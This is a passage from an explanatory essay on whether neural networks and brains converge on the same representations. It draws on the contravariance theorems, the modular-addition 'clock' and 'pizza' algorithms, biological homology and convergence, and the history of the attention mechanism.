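With invented values of e = 0.1, L = 2, θ = 0.9 and d = 100, the networks must share at least 96% of their units one step back and at least 36% three steps back. Four steps back, the formula gives a negative number, so it no longer guarantees any shared units. If L were below 1, the guaranteed share would instead rise towards the input. The exact theorem covers a network of any depth, but the approximate one may be informative only for the last few layers, depending on constants that nobody has yet measured.

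### Whether brains meet the conditions

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable", but only for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

It is unclear whether brains are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that they are, because spare neurons use energy and evolution would tend to remove them, but they list measuring minimality as future work. Many neurons in the cortex have similar preferences, and extra copies would weaken the guarantee by widening the layer without increasing the number of units the task requires. With 80 required units and 300 spare ones, the minimum share would be 80/380, or about 21%. Copies also affect the method that compares systems by which pairs of pictures evoke similar patterns, so two systems with the same kinds of unit in different numbers can score very differently on it.

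For artificial networks, Yamins and Nayebi expect the ratio of required units to width to be moderate or high. They point out that large language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the extra units are useful. This evidence is indirect, and they say a proper estimate would need experiments such as pruning a layer or retraining the network with a narrower one.

The theorems also assume that both systems receive the same inputs and produce the same final outputs. Two networks trained on the same labelled photographs come close to meeting this condition. An animal's visual system has no obvious last layer, so a researcher who wants to apply the theorems to it must decide which brain area counts as the end and what task that area performs.

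The layers must correspond as well. Yamins and Nayebi's proofs allow networks of different widths and depths if their steps can be paired up, and one version lets a layer's counterparts spread over several neighbouring layers of the other network. But the main theorems cover activity that flows in only one direction, while cortical areas also send signals back to earlier areas. The theorems are proved for two nonlinear functions, one with a sharp bend and a smoothed version of it. Yamins and Nayebi think the reasoning will carry over to recurrent networks and other functions. In transformers they prove that units match within the attention and feedforward parts of each block, but not in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

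Finally, the claim that exceptions are vanishingly rare assumes that weights are spread evenly over all their possible values. Training doesn't choose weights this way. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

The basic idea has some experimental support. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that harder tasks made the activity of separately trained recurrent networks more similar over time, even as their weights became more different. The principle predicts this, since many sets of weights can carry out the same computation. But the result is about pairs of artificial networks, and the extension to brains remains a hypothesis.

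### One best representation, or many

The contravariance theorems concern systems that solve the same task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world even if they learned different tasks from different kinds of data. Part of their evidence is that models trained on pictures and models trained on text align more closely as they become more capable. On this view, pictures and sentences are both evidence about one reality, which good models recover. Yamins and Nayebi regard this as a separate claim from theirs and expect solutions to different tasks to align much less than solutions to the same task.

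Some of the evidence for this convergence depends on how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that wider and deeper models tend to get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. After a correction that gives each score a proper zero point, there was little evidence that models converge on the same overall geometry, but the similarity in which items are neighbours remained. For example, two models might both place a picture of a wolf closest to a picture of a husky, but place a picture of a canoe at different relative distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that distances do not match even among close neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, on which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. It presents this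 as a refinement of the Platonic one, since matching the full geometry would also preserve neighbours.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, reject the idea of a single best representation. Umwelt is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but cannot see red, and neither their vision nor ours is more correct. Bosch and colleagues argue that a system's representations are compromises among many constraints, including its senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings, and that two systems align to the extent that their constraints overlap.

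The dispute is mostly about how to interpret differences. If there is one best representation, then whatever two good systems fail to share should be error or noise. Bosch and colleagues answer that many of the differences are systematic and useful:

- Bogong moths have visual neurons that serve as a star compass, and mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor where humans have three.
- People develop new specialised brain areas through learning to read, and even through long childhood experience with Pokémon.
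- Most vision networks with conventional training rely more on texture than people do, while people rely more on overall shape.

A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that these systems differ because each has limited capacity and data, and that the differences would shrink if those limits were lifted. Bosch and colleagues doubt this, since a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would still not see as a human does. They also argue that the reply does not explain the differences that exist now. The reply is hard to test, because any remaining difference can be attributed to a system not being capable enough yet.

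The evidence for alignment is also weaker because the models in these studies are less varied than they look. They are trained on human-made pictures and categories, and their architectures often incorporate ideas from human vision. Bosch and colleagues suggest that researchers may therefore have found one cluster of systems that share a human-like Umwelt. They propose training models with very different data, architectures and objectives to find out where the cluster ends. They accept that some representations may be universal. For example, sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all register a solid obstacle. But Bosch and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between the needs of different animals, not to a general tendency towards one model of the world.

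*The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) offers a third explanation, that the pressure to compress information under changing conditions leaves only a few solutions. A system that recognises cows by the grass behind them needs more and more exceptions as its surroundings vary, such as for cows on a beach, while a system that recognises a cow's shape avoids them. To test this against the simpler explanation that shared pictures, tasks and architectures are enough to align networks with brains, Dittrich and Kinne propose keeping data and architecture fixed while varying the range of conditions that a network meets in training. If the simpler explanation is right, accuracy on familiar kinds of input should account for nearly all the alignment. Their own theory predicts that the range of conditions will matter too.

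The Umwelt hypothesis is the best fit to the evidence so far, partly because it is a more modest claim. It is also compatible with contravariance, because a hard task shared by two systems is one of the overlapping constraints that would make them align.

### A task small enough to inspect

Researchers can examine almost completely how a small network does modular addition, whereas nobody can list all the ways of recognising a face. In modular addition, numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with a limit of 59 and found that networks with perfect accuracy could use different procedures.

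One procedure, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, works like a clock. The network places each number at a point on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the result. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Adding angles this way requires multiplying quantities that depend on the two inputs, as in cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and a transformer's attention mechanism can perform that multiplication.

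The other procedure, which Zhong and colleagues call the pizza, starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies near the centre of the circle, at 15°. The midpoint of 5 and 8 lies further out on the opposite side, at 195°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same straight line through the centre. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, and unless the midpoint is the centre itself, the network only has to find which slices contain it. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and ordinary units with a bend at zero compute those easily.

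The pizza procedure fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre, where the slices meet, so it doesn't identify the answer. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in a different order on each, so that pairs which are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of its answers right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

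The weakness also lets researchers tell the procedures apart by a network's outputs. The score a pizza network gives the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle, unlike the score from a clock network. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores that each isolated circle produced, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

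The architecture mostly determined which procedure a network learned for the same task. Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting that moved gradually from constant attention to ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza procedure to the clock procedure. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched, probably because their ordinary layers had become more capable relative to attention.

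Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, as did between about 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues set a strict standard for a circle, so some of the other arrangements may have been nearly circular. But the team also found numbers arranged along lines and complicated three-dimensional curves, and left the procedures those networks used for later study.

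These results don't refute the contravariance principle, which allows easy tasks to have many solutions. Addition modulo 59 is an easy task, with only 3,481 possible questions. But the results do show that models can solve identical problems perfectly using different procedures, and that an architectural choice can determine which procedure a model uses.

### One algorithm at a coarser description

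Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. The idea comes from the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 that meets both conditions is 10.

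This method works exactly only when the limit is a product of suitable smaller numbers, and 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues found that the networks use an approximate form. Each unit responds to a set of numbers spaced at a regular step around the circle, and its response weakens from the middle of the set towards the edges. The set includes the correct answer and many wrong ones. Units with other spacings respond to other sets, and the correct answer is the one that gets support from all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of spacings needed for a clear result grows only with the logarithm of the limit.

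McCracken and colleagues tested the account on transformers and on simpler networks without attention, using one to four layers and many training settings. After a mathematical relabelling of the numbers, individual units from clock, pizza and simpler networks had responses of the same form. In many of the trained networks, they could replace the units with fitted wave functions without losing accuracy. The number of spacings also grew with the logarithm of the limit, as they had predicted. With a limit of 66, which has several factors, the spacings tended to be ones that divide it exactly, as expected if the networks were approximating the remainder method.

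The account is incomplete. Simple wave functions were not enough in the deeper layers of transformers, so the researchers had to add a more complicated form. They also do not know why adding a layer, or letting the network learn how to encode its inputs, reduces the number of spacings from about half the limit to a handful. They ask whether they and earlier researchers have missed a significant difference between what networks with many spacings learn and what networks with few learn.

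Whether the clock and the pizza are the same procedure then depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists in different data structures. The comparison is partly fair, because the clock and the pizza share a strategy and differ in some of the steps. But they also have different weak spots, which is the kind of evidence that distinguishes one calculator's procedure from another's.

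Almost any two systems look the same if described coarsely enough, so a shared description is informative only if a network could succeed at the task without fitting it. This description meets that condition, because a network that had memorised all 3,481 answers would be equally accurate without needing units with regular spacings, and there would be no reason to expect a logarithm. When researchers claim that a network and a brain area have converged, they should describe both specifically enough to exclude other ways of doing the task.

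### Memory, architecture and energy

Architecture had a similar effect in a case closer to neuroscience. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* describes recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves at each step, learning to remember sequences. These networks learn to hold the items in separate slots, and recordings from the prefrontal cortex show a similar arrangement. If the designers add an external memory, where the network can store and retrieve patterns, the network learns to track its position in the sequence much as an animal tracks its position in space. This is a form of path integration like that in the hippocampus and nearby areas.

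The task alone doesn't determine the algorithm here. If a researcher had trained only the networks with an external memory, those networks and the hippocampus would have seemed to converge on the task's natural solution. The two results support a narrower claim, that a brain area's wiring and its task together favour a particular algorithm. They also count against treating either network as a model of memory in general.

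Energy use and other limits also narrow the choice of solutions. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* acknowledges that many architectures could in principle solve a task with any algorithm, but argues that brains and trained networks agree because both face a few simple limits. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and both firing and strong connections use energy. Under these limits, two neurons representing two unrelated quantities often use the least energy when each represents one, whereas without the limits any mixture would work equally well.

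A small experiment by Devon Jarvis and colleagues shows that changing the data can change which solution a network learns. The network has to sort four points into two classes. Two of the points' coordinates give the class only in combination, while a third gives it directly. When the gap between the classes on the third coordinate is large, the network relies on that coordinate and needs only two hidden units. When the gap is small, it uses a separate unit for each point. Jarvis and colleagues explained the switch by how quickly the network learns each solution. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* derives the same switch from the energy each solution requires, since reading a tiny difference takes strong connections.

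A brain and a network could converge because they have similar resource limits, even if the task alone would allow several solutions. The convergence would still be real, but it would depend on the network's designers having included the right limits. The paper calls its own thesis "a long way from substantiated". Its best examples come from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, where researchers can at least state the task. In vision, according to the paper, they often don't know what the task is, so they cannot work out how many solutions it allows.

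## What biology infers from shared ancestry and from independent evolution

In 1843, the anatomist Richard Owen defined homology as the same organ in different animals "under every variety of form and function". Darwin's theory later explained this sameness by common descent. Currie's *Comparative Thinking in Biology* gives a common modern test for homology, which is whether the most recent common ancestor of two lineages also had the trait. Analogous traits, which biologists now often call homoplastic, fail this test.

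Hummingbirds, penguins and kiwis all inherited their wings from a winged ancestor, but hummingbirds fly with theirs, penguins swim with theirs, and kiwis do neither. Birds and bats evolved flight separately. A bird flies on feathers anchored to its arm, and a bat on skin stretched between very long fingers. Their common ancestor had forelimbs but couldn't fly, so the two wings are homologous as forelimbs and analogous as wings.

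The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates are the best-known case of analogy. Both use a lens to focus an image onto a retina, yet the animals' common ancestor had at most a simple light-sensitive spot. Despite their similar optics, the two eyes have differently wired retinas. In octopuses, nerve fibres leave from the back of the retina, whereas in vertebrates they run across the front and exit through a gap, which causes the blind spot. Analogous parts can therefore do the same job by partly different means, and homologous parts can do different jobs.

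### What convergence is used to prove

Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, an extinct group of marine reptiles, evolved flippers independently. According to *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (Powell and Mariscal, 2015), this strongly suggests that the flippers have similar functions. *Convergence as Evidence* (Currie, 2013) argues that such cases are central to confirming adaptive hypotheses, which claim that a trait spread because it helped its owners cope with a particular problem. The inference projects a pairing of trait and environment from one lineage onto another.

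Cats have an unusually wide gap between their front teeth and their molars, and they kill by clamping their jaws around the throat of their prey. If the gap is an adaptation for this, it must help cats grip a windpipe, and it must have spread among their ancestors because it helped. An engineer could check the first claim with a model jaw. A single lineage could have acquired the gap for another reason and put it to use later, but this is less plausible if several lineages evolved the same gap along with the same way of killing.

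Marsupial predators have evolved dog-like skulls at least four times, but as far as anyone knows, no marsupial has evolved a cat-like one. Currie reports two possible explanations. One is that marsupial molars come through at a single point on each side of the jaw, while those of other mammals come through at several, which may leave less room for specialised teeth. The other is that a newborn marsupial needs a strong jaw very early to climb to its mother's pouch, and this may be the constraint. In either case, natural selection can act only on the variants that an animal's development produces. A lineage that fails to converge may therefore face the same problem as the others but be unable to evolve their solution. Architecture has a similar effect on networks, as when fixed attention led the small transformers to the pizza procedure.

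Convergence does not prove adaptation. Losos argues in *Convergence, Adaptation and Constraint* that it often results from natural selection, but warns that a trait can evolve repeatedly in one environment for reasons other than selection on that trait. The amount of convergence also depends on how finely one describes it. Currie argues that anyone can find more convergences by choosing vaguer descriptions, and objects to a classification that treats carrion beetles and hyenas as ecological equivalents because both eat dead animals. Ears are a better example because the shared trait is specific. Insects evolved an ear with a vibrating drum more than 20 times, and vertebrates evolved a structurally similar one through very different developmental mechanisms. Describing the trait as "some way of sensing vibration" would cover far more animals but tell us less about any of them.

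### Same psychology, different physiology

Philosophers have used convergence to argue that creatures can have similar minds without having similar brains. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, argued against the theory that two creatures are in the same type of psychological state only if they are in the same type of physical state. They pointed out that unrelated animals often evolve similar bodies and behaviour in response to similar problems while their physiology remains quite different. The same might be true of psychology, and the theory would be false if an animal shared our psychology but not our physiology. They saw no particular reason to suppose that the physiology of pain in humans has much in common with that of pain in distantly related species.

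Block and Fodor say that this argument depends on the assumption that convergence applies to psychology, and they do not name a species in which anyone had shown this. They add that it is probably possible to build a machine that resembles an organism psychologically but differs from it physically. Malach would welcome that conclusion, but the reasoning behind it weakens the case for using a network to learn about the brain's procedure. If convergent selection can produce the same psychological state from different physiology, we learn little about how either system produces the state by finding it in both.

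In *The Mind Incarnate* (2004), the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro replies that the constraints that lead two lineages to the same ability may also force them to achieve it in similar ways. If there are only a few ways to build a mind like ours, creatures that evolved one independently should have similar mechanisms. Shapiro also argues that many physical differences are irrelevant. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design pull corks in the same way, so they are not two different ways of being a corkscrew. A double-lever corkscrew and a waiter's folding corkscrew do work differently. By this standard, Block and Fodor would need an animal whose nervous system produces pain by a different method, and a difference in chemistry alone might not be enough.

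The laws of optics allow few ways for an eye to form an image, and animals have repeatedly evolved the same ones. But different lineages have made their lenses transparent with different proteins, and the octopus's retina is wired differently from ours. The philosopher Paul Griffiths, whom Currie quotes, thinks convergence is typically limited in this way. He calls similarities that come from shared selective function "shallow" because they diverge when examined in more detail. Currie expects exceptions. Whether minds are among them depends on how many solutions their tasks allow, which is the question behind the contravariance principle.

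### What common descent supports

Shared ancestry is often better evidence of a shared mechanism than convergence is, which is the strongest objection to giving independent similarities the most weight. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, worked out when shared ancestry justifies inferring a shared mechanism.

Suppose that people perform some behaviour because of an internal mechanism M, and that another species performs the same behaviour, which a different mechanism, A, could also produce. To decide whether the other species has M too, Sober borrows a method that biologists use to reconstruct family trees, which is to prefer the history with the fewest evolutionary changes. Suppose also that an early ancestor had neither mechanism. If both species have M, one change is enough, because a later common ancestor could have acquired M and passed it on. If people have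 M and the other species has A, at least two changes must have occurred. So the hypothesis that both have M is simpler.

This advantage disappears if other species between the two on the family tree lack the behaviour. The behaviour then probably evolved twice, and evolving M twice takes no fewer changes than evolving M once and A once. Sober says that common ancestry therefore gives us no reason to expect the causes of "slave-making" in some social insects to resemble those of human slavery. The advantage also disappears if the two species turn out to use different neural machinery, even when they inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor.

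Sober justifies counting changes by appealing to probability. He assumes that a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it, that none of the probabilities is exactly 0 or 1, and that lineages evolve independently after they split. It follows that

P(people have M | the other species has M) > P(people have M | the other species has A)

The human case has a likelihood ratio greater than 1 in favour of M in the other species, though the result doesn't establish how much greater. It also explains why close relatives are usually better guides than distant ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correlation between an ancestor's trait and that of each of two descendants is 0.8. The correlation between the descendants is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A third species split off earlier, and the correlation between the ancestor all three share and the later ancestor of the first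 two is 0.9. If the trait changes at a steady rate in every branch, the correlation along the third species' longer branch is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Its correlation with either of the others is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.52.

Greater distance between two systems therefore weakens the inference from ancestry, but in Malach's argument it strengthens the inference from convergence. These claims are compatible because the two inferences support different conclusions. When very different systems share a feature, that is good evidence it matters for the task. A behaviour inherited by close relatives is good evidence that the hidden machinery behind it is the same, so a macaque is usually a better guide than a network to how a human brain area works.

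Machines share no ancestry with us. Sober speculates that we would have no justification for extrapolating from our own case to intelligent life that evolved on another planet. He thinks the same is arguably true of computers, since we built them to produce the behaviour in question. He doesn't rule out attributing mental states to them, but we would have to argue from their own behaviour, as scientists do whenever they infer a hidden cause.

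This seems too strong for systems that have faced the same demanding problem. Sober allows correlations that do not come from ancestry. If influenza is spreading through a town, one resident's illness is evidence about another's even if they are unrelated, because they share an environment. A task could be a common cause in the same way. If it strongly favours M over A, finding M in people should raise the probability of M in any other system that has had to solve the task. But this inference requires that the task favour M over the alternatives that would produce the same behaviour, and success at the task alone does not establish that. An inference from ancestry does not require this premise, because ancestry can transmit M even when A would have worked equally well.

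### Where a copied design belongs

A mechanism can pass from parents to offspring because offspring inherit what they need to grow it again. Currie notes that kittens inherit developmental resources from their mother, not a template of her teeth. The new jaws that grow from those resources include even details that no one has noticed.

A borrowed name transmits nothing, since designers can choose it whatever the brain's own mechanism turns out to be.

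The link between a copied design and its source is stronger than a shared name but weaker than inheritance, and its strength varies by feature. The preferences of the Neocognitron's S-cells depended on what Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. If the cat's cells had behaved differently, Fukushima would presumably have built something else, so the link for that feature is as real as heredity. There is no link for anything Hubel and Wiesel had not discovered, and an engineer has to fill those gaps with something that works.

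Teaching may be the closest parallel in Sober's discussion to networks learning from human writing. Children of Korean speakers are more likely to speak Korean, though there is no gene for Korean, and students of the same teacher tend to resemble one another. These common causes support some inferences, but a pupil can learn to give the teacher's answers without learning how the teacher arrives at them. The same is true of networks that learn from human writing, though their resemblance to people may still be informative about whatever the writing passes on.

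Even an AI component copied faithfully from the brain can end up doing a different job, because training adjusts its weights to suit the network's objective, much as evolution adapted the penguin's wing for swimming.

### Counting origins instead of species

In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed that comparisons between species often exaggerate how much evidence they provide. He imagined 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. A graph of two traits, such as body size and brain size, might show a strong correlation across the 40. But if the members of each group are alike because they inherited their traits from a recent ancestor, the correlation may reflect a single difference between two ancestors. Felsenstein proposed comparing neighbours on the family tree, so that each comparison reflects only what has changed since the two split. In his example, the association would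 appear only in the single comparison between the groups.

The same rule applies to networks. Suppose researchers examine 50 networks, and all of them contain units that resemble a certain kind of neuron. If developers made 40 of the networks by downloading a single model and training it a little further, the units in those 40 may have arisen once, in that model. The units would then have at most 11 separate origins, not 50. Sober makes a related point about two urns of coloured balls. Drawing a thousand balls from one urn instead of a single ball gives us no more information about the other urn, unless something connects the contents of the two.

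Eleven may still be too many, because counting starting models accounts for only one kind of connection between networks. A network can take its architecture from one source, its training data from another and its training method from a third, so networks do not have family trees like those of animals.

Networks trained from different random weights have separate origins in a limited sense, like the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean. On different islands, these lizards evolved the same set of body forms, each suited to a particular microhabitat, and biologists have treated this as a natural experiment in whether evolution repeats itself. Powell and Mariscal argue that it doesn't test whether the same forms would evolve from a very different starting point, because the lizards, though geographically isolated, all began with very similar developmental equipment, which may have steered them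 towards the same forms. Two copies of AlexNet trained on the same photographs are in much the same position.

Powell and Mariscal call this kind of outcome "Gouldian repetition" when the shared starting point was itself an accident of history, after Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that a replay of life's history would turn out very differently. They call the other cases "true convergence". A high number of repetitions doesn't show which kind they are. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, and insects and spiders have evolved a resemblance to ants more than 70 times, but the first requires that beetles exist and the second that ants do. According to Powell and Mariscal, a few highly independent repetitions are better evidence than many that depend on the same history.

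### One old gene in many eyes

Biologists often use distance on the family tree as a rough measure of whether traits evolved independently. This measure can mislead because distantly related animals sometimes build separately evolved organs with genes inherited from a common ancestor, which is called deep homology. The standard example is Pax6, a gene that helps start eye formation in animals as different as insects and vertebrates. In 1995, Walter Gehring's laboratory activated the mouse version of the gene in parts of fruit flies that do not normally have eyes, and compound fly eyes grew there.

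The discovery raised the question of whether eyes had evolved independently. Powell and Mariscal argue that complex eyes had. The common ancestor of insects and vertebrates probably had Pax6 and both main types of light-sensitive cell, but most evidence suggests that it lacked complex eyes. And although Pax6 triggers the growth of an eye, it isn't responsible for the particular arrangement of lens and retina that makes two eyes look convergent. Powell and Mariscal are less sure about light-sensitive cells, which may have originated only once, and they consider it an open question whether such cells would evolve again.

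A shared ingredient undermines independence only if it produces the resemblance in question. Biologists test this by disabling a gene and observing which features change. Researchers can test artificial networks in a similar way, by retraining them without the suspected ingredient or by examining an untrained control, as Song and colleagues did for face-selective units. Nearly all artificial networks share one ingredient with brains, because the artificial neuron is a simplified nerve cell. That shared ingredient matters for a given similarity if such units would produce it whatever the task, and much less if the similarity appears only after training on a particular problem.

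### Crows, apes and the brains of birds

Crows and apes are a good test because their abilities seem similar although their brains have very different structures. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. In a 2004 review in *Science*, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued that apes and corvids, the family that includes crows and jays, both rely on causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and planning ahead. They concluded that complex cognition had evolved more than once in response to similar social and ecological problems.

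Part of their evidence came from western scrub-jays, which hide food and return for it later. In an experiment by Clayton and Anthony Dickinson, jays hid wax worms, which they prefer but which go bad, and peanuts, which keep. Birds that had learned that worms decay searched for worms after a few hours and for peanuts after several days, so they seemed to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. In another experiment, jays that had been watched while hiding food moved it to new places once they were alone, but only if they had previously stolen from other birds. Emery and Clayton took this as a sign that the birds were using their own experience as thieves to anticipate theft.

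If these abilities evolved separately, ancestry gives no reason to think that a jay plans the way an ape does. The case has to rest on the details of the behaviour, which leave room for disagreement. Stealing food might make a jay more cautious about having been watched, even if it has no idea what another bird intends.

Three 2025 papers in *Science* examined the pallium, the part of the brain that includes the neocortex in mammals. Most of the bird pallium consists of clusters of cells instead of the neocortex's six layers, but its sensory circuits are connected in a similar way. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced how these circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons at corresponding points in the circuits originated at different times and in different regions of the embryo, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved the similar circuits independently.

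The other two papers compared the cells themselves. Inhibitory neurons dampen the activity of other cells, and Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that birds share most of their types of these neurons with mammals and reptiles. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampal region were also similar across the groups, but those elsewhere in the pallium had diverged. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in each type of cell. They also found that inhibitory neurons were closely similar, while excitatory neurons varied in how similar they were. Some neurons in the bird pallium most closely resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

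The similar circuits support Shapiro's view, because two lineages with similar sensory needs seem to have evolved similar wiring as well as similar behaviour. But both lineages built that wiring partly from inherited cell types, which may have made some arrangements easier to evolve than others. An artificial network inherits no cell types, so if one developed the same circuit layout without its designers specifying it, that would be a more independent repetition than the bird's.

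None of the three papers studied crows or apes, and none tested cognition. Similar sensory circuits in chicks and mice make it more plausible that corvids and apes also plan and remember in similar ways, but the circuits for planning could still have diverged. Testing this would require comparing activity in those circuits while corvids and apes solve the same problem.

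## Borrowed ideas put to the test: attention, capsules and reward prediction

Unlike biologists, who have to reconstruct where a crow's abilities came from, engineers can usually say where they got an idea, and they often name the component after its source. Drew McDermott ridiculed this habit in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), admitting that he shared it. He called names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" wishful mnemonics. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his verdict that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

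Ireson-Paine, in a web page also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, reports that McDermott spent three pages on the label "is a". Programs that store knowledge as a network of linked terms often join "canary" to "bird" with an "is a" link. A person reading the diagram understands that canaries are a kind of bird, but the program has only a link, whose effect depends on the code that uses it.

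Mitchell found wishful names on tests as well as programs. When machines beat the human scores on datasets with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their titles, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were becoming better readers than people. But machines could succeed on many of these datasets by exploiting statistical shortcuts. So a good score on a test called "attention" would not be enough to show that a component does what attention does in people.

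Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, describe borrowing in both directions. AI took "neuron", "memory" and "learning" from the sciences of brain and mind, and those sciences took "coding", "channel" and "information processing" from engineering. Floridi and Nobre argue that such words bring assumptions with them. People who speak of machine learning start comparing it with the way children learn, and may not ask whether the comparison makes sense. Sometimes people choose a word for its assumptions. John McCarthy had agreed to call a collection of papers "Automata Studies", and was disappointed when the contributors wrote about automata. He recalled inventing the term "artificial intelligence" later, while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. Words can also lose their old associations, as "alcohol" did. It comes from an Arabic word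 for a fine metallic powder used as eyeliner.

Floridi and Nobre think "attention" means very different things in brain science, where it covers the processes that prioritise signals relevant to what a person or animal is doing, and in machine learning, where it is a way of calculating weights. They consider the similarities superficial and negligible. However, they reach this view mainly by comparing definitions, and the definition of a calculation doesn't settle what it achieves inside a trained network. McDermott's G0034 test requires experiments to find that out.

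### What attention computes

In 2014 a neural translation system typically had an encoder, which compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder, which wrote the translation from that list. Performance fell as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was the cause. Their encoder kept a separate list, or annotation, for every source word, and their decoder went back to the annotations each time it produced a word.

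A small network, trained along with the rest, scores how well each annotation h₁, …, hₙ fits the decoder's current state s. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted sum c:

eⱼ = a(s, hⱼ)

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) ÷ (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ

Suppose the decoder is translating "the red house" into French and is about to produce "maison". The scores and annotations below are invented, and each annotation is a single number instead of the 2,000 used in the real system.

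| Source word | Score e | exp(e) | Weight α | Annotation h | Contribution αh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 |
| red | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 5 | 0.57 |
| house | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 | 10 | 8.44 |
| Total | | 23.80 | 1 (before rounding) | | 9.09 |

The result, 9.09, is close to the annotation for "house" but still includes a little of the other two words.

Bahdanau and colleagues mostly described this as searching, and named the model RNNsearch. They wrote that the calculation "implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder" only as an intuitive explanation. According to *The Story of Attention's Development*, a summary of an account by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, cognitive processes inspired the idea. Bahdanau has since recalled thinking of how his gaze moved between the two texts during translation exercises at school, and he credits Bengio with suggesting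 the word "attention" late in the writing. The designers therefore took a word and an everyday observation about reading from psychology, but no detailed theory of how attention works.

The mechanism improved translation. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the model with the mechanism scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while an otherwise similar model without it scored 17.82. The model with the mechanism also performed no worse on sentences of 50 words or more. Its weights were easy to interpret. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it gave the most weight first to "Area", then to "Economic", then to "European". When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both English words while choosing "l'", since the French article depends on the noun that follows.

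This is some evidence of a shared job. The decoder gives priority to the words that matter for its current step, which fits the meaning Floridi and Nobre give for attention in brain science. But many psychological theories explain attention as a response to limited capacity, where a person has to ignore some things to deal with others. The decoder never ignores a word completely, because the softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. The designers also added the mechanism to remove a capacity limit, so that the encoder no longer had to fit the whole sentence into one list.

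### Grouping similar things

Transformers, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a version of attention called self-attention, which assigns weights between the items in an input. The model computes two lists of numbers for each item, a query and a key. To score a pair of items, it multiplies one's query by the other's key entry by entry, adds up the products and rescales the sum. A vision transformer does this with small patches of an image.

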